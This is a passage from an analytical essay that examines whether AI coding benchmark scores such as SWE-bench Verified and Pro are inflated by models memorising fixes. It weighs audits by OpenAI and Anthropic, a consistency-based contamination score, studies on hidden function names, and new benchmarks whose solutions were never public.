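Two other precautions in *SWE Atlas* are weaker than they look. The researchers chose projects under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They argue that AI companies are therefore unlikely to train on these projects, but they could not check this. The agents also had internet access, so a close match could have come from a download. The researchers searched the agents' logs and found that two OpenAI models had looked for files on GitHub in 4 of 210 attempts, all of which failed.

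### Recall under questioning and recall in use

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark's fixes. GPT-5 could rewrite each model's instructions and supply the first words of its reply. A judge model graded how much new detail each reply contained, and people reviewed the most serious cases.

The questions gave the models different amounts of information. GPT-5.2 received most of the issue's title before it recalled the Django login condition, and Claude Opus 4.5 received a description of the Astropy change before it quoted the old code. Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier, and it also gave the correct line numbers for the Django username fix, which are much harder to infer than the fix itself.

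These conversations show that the models could reproduce parts of the benchmark, but not that they do so when solving a task. All three were chat models, because OpenAI left out models that reason at length before answering. Developers usually report benchmark scores for reasoning models, which might rely on memory more or less often than chat models do.

The best evidence of recall during whole tasks comes from a different part of the audit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that task includes the sentence "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." The numbers are Django versions, and Django did add the parameter in 4.1.

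In this case the model remembered something that it needed and could hardly have worked out. But this was a fact about Django's public features, of the kind found in release notes, and any programmer who uses a recent version might know it. The model may not have memorised a line of the actual patch, so a function-reproduction test could show nothing unusual on this task, even though memory probably determined the result.

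OpenAI says that models that have seen the problems are more likely to succeed, and this example is its main evidence. OpenAI didn't compare success rates on remembered and unremembered tasks. If all 31 successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. Recall could also have helped on easier tasks, where success wouldn't look suspicious.

#### Flawed tests

In the same audit, engineers also reviewed 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They judged that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description, including hidden requirements like `edit_only`. Failing such a task is weak evidence about a model's ability, and a model that solves one may be relying on memory.

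In July 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the company checked the tasks. An automatic filter picked out 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

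The July audit looked for broken tasks, not memorised ones, so it doesn't weaken the earlier finding that recall was rarer on Pro. But it does make a surprising success on Pro harder to interpret, because some of the broken tasks have tests that an incomplete fix can pass. A model can therefore pass them without remembering the fix or finding a proper one.

### How developers screen their own scores

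AI companies can check for signs of memorisation before they publish a score. In a footnote to its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that its memorisation screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds when those problems are excluded. The footnote doesn't give the number of flagged problems or the scores on the rest.

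*SWE Atlas* appears to misread the footnote when it reports that Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. The footnote contains no such statement, and the published scores suggest that the problems were included. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* (2026) gives the scores on Pro as 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 53.4% for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure matches the one Anthropic had published a few days earlier for the full set.

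That earlier figure appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, and in this one Anthropic describes the screening in detail. It works in four steps:

1. A Claude model compares every patch with the human one and estimates the probability that the tested model memorised it. Exact copying counts as evidence if the problem had other reasonable solutions, and so does distinctive wording in comments. The instructions tell Claude to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
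2. A simpler program looks for long comments that match the human patch word for word.
3. If either check flags any attempt by any of the compared models, Anthropic removes the problem for all of them.
4. Anthropic recalculates the scores at every possible cut-off for the estimated probability, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

The instruction to ignore unavoidable similarities addresses the same difficulty as in the `due_date` example, where there was only one obvious way to write the function. But it relies on Claude's judgement, and Anthropic doesn't report how often that judgement is right. Anthropic could test the screen on problems written after the model's training, where every flag would be a false alarm.

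At a cut-off of 0.7, the screen removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On the full benchmarks, the lead was 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual, so most of the improvement remains. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, and adds that the model made similar gains on private benchmarks.

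The system card also contains evidence that memory made some difference. Opus 4.6 and another older model did worse on the flagged problems than on the others, while Mythos Preview did about equally well on both. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. In one case the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then at the end produced the exact helper functions from the human patch. The system card also says that no solutions to Pro have leaked publicly, which is hard to reconcile with the signs of memorisation Anthropic found in all three benchmarks.

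Part of that pattern could come from how the screen selects problems. A patch that closely resembles the human fix will usually pass the tests, so the screen will flag a large share of the problems Mythos Preview solved. Removing those problems would narrow its lead even if it had remembered none of the fixes.

#### What the screen can miss

The screen compares a model's patch with the human one, so it may not detect when the model remembers only a small but essential fact. In the `edit_only` case, a model could remember the parameter's name, write all the code itself and produce a patch that looks original.

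OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is a reason to think models may reproduce remembered code when they solve whole tasks. OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed to be flawed in ways that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have solved at least about 50 of them.

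Memory is one explanation, but OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too pessimistic. Some hidden requirements can be guessed, particularly by a model that follows a project's naming habits, and o3 may have solved a few of these tasks in some of its 64 attempts. Anthropic could narrow down the explanation by publishing Mythos Preview's results on the flawed tasks and its reasoning about any names the issue hadn't mentioned.

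Anthropic's screen also tests whether memory explains one Claude model's lead over another, which is a narrower question than most readers of a benchmark score have in mind. If two models have both memorised the same problems, the lead can be genuine even though both scores are too high.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards should not be trusted without a published record of such checks, including a second score on any cleaner subset. The Opus 4.7 footnote falls well short of that standard. The Mythos Preview system card comes much closer because it charts the scores at every cut-off and shows how many problems remain.

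### Looking for the same answer in separate sessions

Outsiders can't apply Anthropic's screen to attempts that a company keeps private, but they can repeat a task in separate sessions. Song did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, using Song's own method, Cross-Context Verification, and took identical answers as a sign of recall.

Song combines three measurements into a contamination score:

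score = 0.5 × g + 0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × (1 − s)

Here g is the average similarity between the answers and the human patch, d is how much the answers differ from one another, and s is how much their similarity to the human patch varies. A value of 0 means no similarity for g, no difference for d and no variation for s. A score of at least 0.6 counts as contaminated behaviour.

The formula weights consistency heavily. If all the answers are identical, d and s are both zero and the score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × g. An answer that the model repeats exactly therefore counts as contaminated if its similarity to the human patch is at least 0.2, which is a weak resemblance.

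This is a serious problem for tasks with one natural answer. A capable model that had never seen the library program would probably write `due_date` the same way in every session and match the original, so it would get the maximum score of 1.0, the same as a model that had memorised the function. Song's highest scores, 1.000 and 0.956, came from the two short Django fixes. The username issue, as Gemini recalled it for OpenAI, includes the corrected pattern. If the real issue does too, a model could copy the answer from the prompt all five times.

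The third task that Song counts as contaminated is the Astropy task on which the model kept repeating an unofficial solution. The model's answers had a similarity of only 0.28 to the human patch, but their consistency raised the score to 0.64. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion, but it may just have had a settled way of approaching the problem. In a separate run with a copy of the repository, none of its five patches for this task could be applied to the code.

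#### Short answers vary less

Song used greedy decoding, so any differences between the answers come from tiny variations in the hardware's calculations. A longer answer gives those variations more chances to change a token, and one changed token can change the ones that follow.

The results fit this explanation as well as they fit Song's. Answers to the three tasks counted as contaminated averaged 154, 256 and 473 tokens, while answers to the other six averaged between about 1,080 and 1,420. The method may therefore be separating short answers from long ones. Song points out that the model also skipped analysis on the three tasks, but a two-line fix needs little analysis, whether the model remembers it or can easily work it out.

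The choice of tasks makes the problem worse. Song picked the comparison tasks partly because fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards could solve them, so they were harder than the Django fixes. A model would probably give shorter and more consistent answers on easier tasks even if it had seen none of them.

Song reports that the scores perfectly separate the contaminated tasks from the rest, which would happen by chance about 1.2% of the time. But Song sorted the tasks into those groups after seeing how the model behaved, moving one suspected case out of the contaminated group and the repeated Astropy answer into it. With the original labels, the separation is no longer perfect and the probability rises to about 4.8%.

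The two Django patches applied cleanly, which is better evidence of memory than the score. A patch quotes the lines around a change, so a model that wasn't shown the repository must have known parts of those files. But those lines were there before the bug was fixed, so the model could have learned them from an old copy of Django.

A fairer test would use bugs reported after the model's release, with fixes as short as the Django ones. If the model also gave five identical answers to most of these bugs, repetition would not be evidence of memory. Song's interpretation would be much more convincing if the model's answers varied for the new bugs but not for the old ones.

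## What does a result say about general coding ability?

Researchers also use deleted functions to test programming skill. The setup is the same, but the tester runs the project's own tests on the model's function instead of comparing its text with the original.

*Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 projects. The tester removes the body of a function, and the model has to write a new one that passes the project's tests. Models at the time solved more than 90% of the short Python exercises in two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but none reached 30% on REPOCOD.

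Those models are now badly out of date. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) includes more recent results from a similar exercise in several programming languages. A DeepSeek model passed all the tests on 50.7% of the functions, a GPT model on 48.8% and a Claude Sonnet model on 40.4%. On average, the models passed between 86% and 91% of the individual tests, but that average leaves out functions that didn't build, so it overstates how close the failures came to passing.

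A result can reflect skill or recall, depending on the type of score and the age of the code. If the function is older than the model, a pass may come from either. If someone wrote the function after the model's training ended, and didn't copy it from older code, the model can't have memorised it, so a pass is evidence of skill. Interpreting similarity scores requires testing both old and new functions. Scores on new functions show how much a model can guess, and only similarity above that level on old functions is evidence of recall. REPOCOD's functions come from public projects, so a high score there could reflect skill, recall or both.

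### Matching the original and passing the tests

A tester can compare an answer with the original and also run the tests on it. The combination is more informative than either result alone:

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Close match** | Recall, or a function with one obvious form | Recall that was incomplete or out of date |
| **No close match** | Skill, or remembered logic in different words | Weak code, or tests that reject good code |

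A pass adds very little evidence about general coding ability when the answer closely matches the original. The original function passes its own project's tests, so an exact copy will too. A model would usually write a passing close match for `due_date`, the library function with one obvious form, whether or not it had seen the function. A tester also can't measure the benefit of memory by checking whether close matches pass more often. They would pass more often even if the model had memorised nothing, because good programmers often write something close to the original.

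When generated code closely matches the original but fails, the match can still be good evidence of recall, provided the matching text is distinctive. The failure shows that recall didn't help. *MRG-Bench* (2025) notes that generated code can look very similar to the target and still fail to compile or pass the tests. For example, a model might reproduce `check_card` with its jokes but change the limit on fines from 7.35 to 7.53. In a bug-fixing benchmark, a model may also remember the function perfectly from before the fix and reproduce the bug. Ding and colleagues' comparison of whole projects included many failures of this general kind, despite heavy copying.

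The best evidence of skill is an answer that passes the tests without resembling the original, such as the version of `late_fee` that multiplies instead of looping. But it isn't conclusive, because a model can memorise a function's logic and express it in different code, as did the model that reproduced the Bulgarian commission rates from memory.

Passing the tests is also a limited measure of ability. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark score can therefore overstate a model's usefulness even if the model has memorised none of the solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback.

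The tester learns least from an answer that neither matches the original function nor passes the tests. It is weak evidence about the training data, since models fail to reproduce most of the code they have seen. It may not even show that the model wrote bad code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two language models to find benchmark tasks whose tests require more than the description specifies, and had a model relax those tests. Of the patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change, 61% passed the relaxed version. Some of the relaxed tests may be too lenient, although the researchers checked them automatically, but the original tests were probably at fault for many of these failures.

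### From recall to an inflated score

Liang and colleagues write that current evaluations of coding models "may overstate these models' true capabilities". To get from a function-reproduction test to that conclusion takes four steps:

1. The model reproduces the benchmark's code more closely than comparable code.
2. It does so because it remembers that code.
3. It uses the memory when it works on the benchmark's tasks.
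4. It would have failed some of those tasks without the memory.

The evidence for the first step is good. The second has reasonable support, especially from the models' preference for repaired code on old issues and buggy code on new ones. For the third, there are many examples from a few Claude models and scattered ones from others. Hardly anyone has measured the fourth, and the size of the inflation depends on it:

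inflation = (1/N) × Σᵢ [P(pass task i with the memory) − P(pass task i without it)]

N is the number of tasks in the benchmark. A task adds nothing to the sum if the model would have solved it without remembering the fix, even if it remembers the fix perfectly. A task can subtract from the sum if the model recalls an outdated version and stops looking for a better answer.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model solves 80 of them, including all 30 whose fixes it remembers. Its score is 6 points too high if it could have solved 24 of those 30 without the memory, and 24 points too high if it could have solved only 6. A function-reproduction test might give the same result in both cases, because it detects the 30 memories without measuring how many of them the model needed.

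Measuring the fourth step would require testing the same model on the same tasks with and without the memory. Outsiders can't remove a memory from GPT or Claude. Disguising a repository is a partial substitute, but it also hides useful names and makes the code harder to search. Bisharat and colleagues came closer to the right design by training copies of a model on different halves of a set of tasks, but their experiment was small and used a specialised language.

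A function-reproduction test also can't fully support the third step, because a model may recall code from one prompt and not from another. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* makes this point about a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program by running it and reading some documentation. The original source is often public, but the agent can't see it. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. A model that continues a familiar file correctly may likewise fail to recall the same code when it sees only what the code does.

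This is only an analogy, but an agent working on a SWE-bench task also gets a different prompt than in a function-reproduction test, and has to find the code that needs fixing. It may have worked out the fix by the time it opens the file. It also sees the buggy function, which could either help it recall the fix or lead it to write something else.

### Names the task never states

Memory is most likely to change the outcome when a task's tests require something that the model can't work out. OpenAI found a clear case in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws class diagrams. An issue asks for these diagrams to use type hints, which specify the kind of value a variable holds. The human fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. The hidden tests import that function by name, so a correct solution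 without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests load.

A model that has memorised the name has a large advantage here, even if it has memorised nothing else about the fix. OpenAI's reviewers found tests that enforce particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks they examined, or about 49 tasks, a tenth of the whole benchmark. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One SymPy task describes a single fault in a root-finding function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. According to OpenAI, models often fix the described fault and then fail the tests for the other two. Having memorised the original pull request would help with such tasks too.

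#### Supplying the missing information

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested the effect experimentally by giving models some of the information they might otherwise recall from memory. It used 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in which the solution and the hidden tests share at least one new name. The published benchmark includes notes on these names, so the researchers removed the notes and added information back in stages. For a new function, the most detailed version without a description gave the function's name, file and signature, which lists its inputs.

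| Information supplied | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 of 68 | 7 of 68 | 2 of 68 |
| Names only | 37 | 15 | 7 |
| Names, locations and signatures | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| The same, with detailed descriptions | 39 | 19 | 16 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 55.9% to 73.5% when it was given names, locations and signatures. These details don't describe how to write the function, so a model can fail a task because it lacks information that has little to do with programming skill. Remembering the interface could plausibly raise a model's score in the same way.

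The size of the effect is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once per setting. GPT-5.6 Luna fell back from 50 to 39 when it also received detailed descriptions, which shouldn't have made the tasks harder. The descriptions, which another model wrote, may have misled it, or much of the difference may be chance.

Supplying names alone doubled DeepSeek's successes but didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Luna may have guessed many of the names from the project's conventions or remembered them, but the study can't show which. A language model acting as judge rated signatures as harder than names to recover without the solution, which fits the larger gain from supplying both.

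The same problem arises in the TLA+ tasks that Bisharat and colleagues used. One task describes a barrier, which makes a group of processes wait until all of them are ready. The grading requires a property called `BarrierProperty`, which the description never names. Of the 333 unstated names in their tasks, 77 follow conventions of the language, so an experienced user could guess them. Some of the others, including `BarrierProperty`, could be guessed from the subject. In related work that they cite, supplying the names raised correctness up to 11-fold.

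Liang and colleagues' prompt supplies the name of every missing function, so their test can't detect whether a model remembers a name. That may be the kind of memory that matters most on tasks like the Pylint one. A model could score poorly on function reproduction and still pass several benchmark tasks because it has memorised names.

#### When the model should have known the name

Agents sometimes leave out names that the specification gave them, so a missing name is not always the benchmark's fault. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents that extend software over several stages, each with its own specification. Agents failed the tests for the new features in 1,304 stages. In 228 of these, the agent's code stopped the tests from compiling, and mismatched interfaces caused about 140 of those cases (61.4%). When the tests needed a name that the agent's code lacked, the current specification had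 stated it in 44.1% of cases and an earlier one in 30.5%.

So the agents had been given about three quarters of the missing names and still failed to supply them. These interface mismatches account for only about 11% of failed stages. FeatureArc's specifications are presumably more complete than a typical GitHub issue, so unstated names may matter more on SWE-bench. But a tester should read the task before attributing a failure to a hidden name or a success to memory.

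### Memory that is useful at work

A benchmark score that depends partly on memory isn't necessarily misleading. Many programmers use Django and scikit-learn every day, and a model that knows these libraries well will help them more than one that has to look everything up. Such a model can choose the right helper function or remember that a parameter exists in one version and not another. Benchmark designers who want to predict how well a model will help Django programmers shouldn't remove all the benefit of this knowledge. The score is misleading when someone uses it to predict performance on a private codebase, or when the model succeeds by recalling a fix that no real user would need again.

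Memorisation and coding ability can also increase together. The larger OLMo-3 model in Meeus and colleagues' study memorised more functions than the smaller one, and larger models are usually better programmers too. Training on more code can improve both. If the models that recall the most code also have the highest benchmark scores, recall may have raised the scores, or size and training may have increased both. Liang and colleagues' results are ambiguous in this way, because the newer Claude models' code was closer to the original on almost every set of tasks.

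A model can perform well without relying on copying the original text. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in Ding and colleagues' comparison, though it may have used memorised ideas that the overlap measure didn't detect.

### New tasks without a published solution

Tasks whose solutions have never been public give better evidence of ability. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 such tasks from 87 open-source projects. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal chose projects they knew well and wrote both the change requests and the solutions. They weren't allowed to use any bug that someone had already fixed in public. The models worked offline and couldn't read the project's later history.

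The tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench. The median solution changes 471 lines, while the human fixes in the original SWE-bench change about 33 on average. The median request is 148 words. The graders check behaviour through each project's public interface, which is meant to avoid the problem of hidden names. For 35 of the tasks, the researchers confirmed that the grader accepts a valid solution different from the author's.

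Each task has a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1, and a model earns the weight of each criterion it meets. Some criteria are compulsory. If a model meets criteria worth 0.85 but misses a compulsory one, the grader might cap its score at 0.60. On 14 tasks, certain violations, such as editing the project's own tests, reduce the score to zero. Each model attempted each task five times.

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time |
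|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Three other models | 32.2% to 33.5% | 1.0% to 3.0% | 4 to 9 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3% is an average that includes partial credit, and the model earned full credit on only about a quarter of its attempts. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance. The researchers also replaced any attempt that reached its step or output limit. They replaced 27 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 had counted as zeros, Claude Opus 5.5's average would have been about 64%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's.

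These results show that the best coding models can do more than retrieve old fixes. No fix was public, yet Claude Opus 5.5 met every criterion at least once on 47 tasks, most of which required changes across several files. The partial scores also support this conclusion, since 83% of its attempts earned at least 0.4.

The difference between these scores and the much higher ones on SWE-bench Verified is not a measure of memorisation. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because current models found them difficult, and Claude Opus 5.5 gets full marks on 27% of attempts. They also report results from DeepSWE, another benchmark with original tasks that no project had merged, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 72% under pass-or-fail grading. Neither benchmark has published solutions, so a difference of 45 points can evidently come from the choice of tasks and the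 strictness of the grading, without memorised solutions.

A model may also know a project well even when the task is new. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the projects are public and that their code is probably in the models' training data. Most of the tasks start from versions of the code dated August or September 2026, but much of each project will be older than that. A company with private software would therefore need to test the models on its own code.
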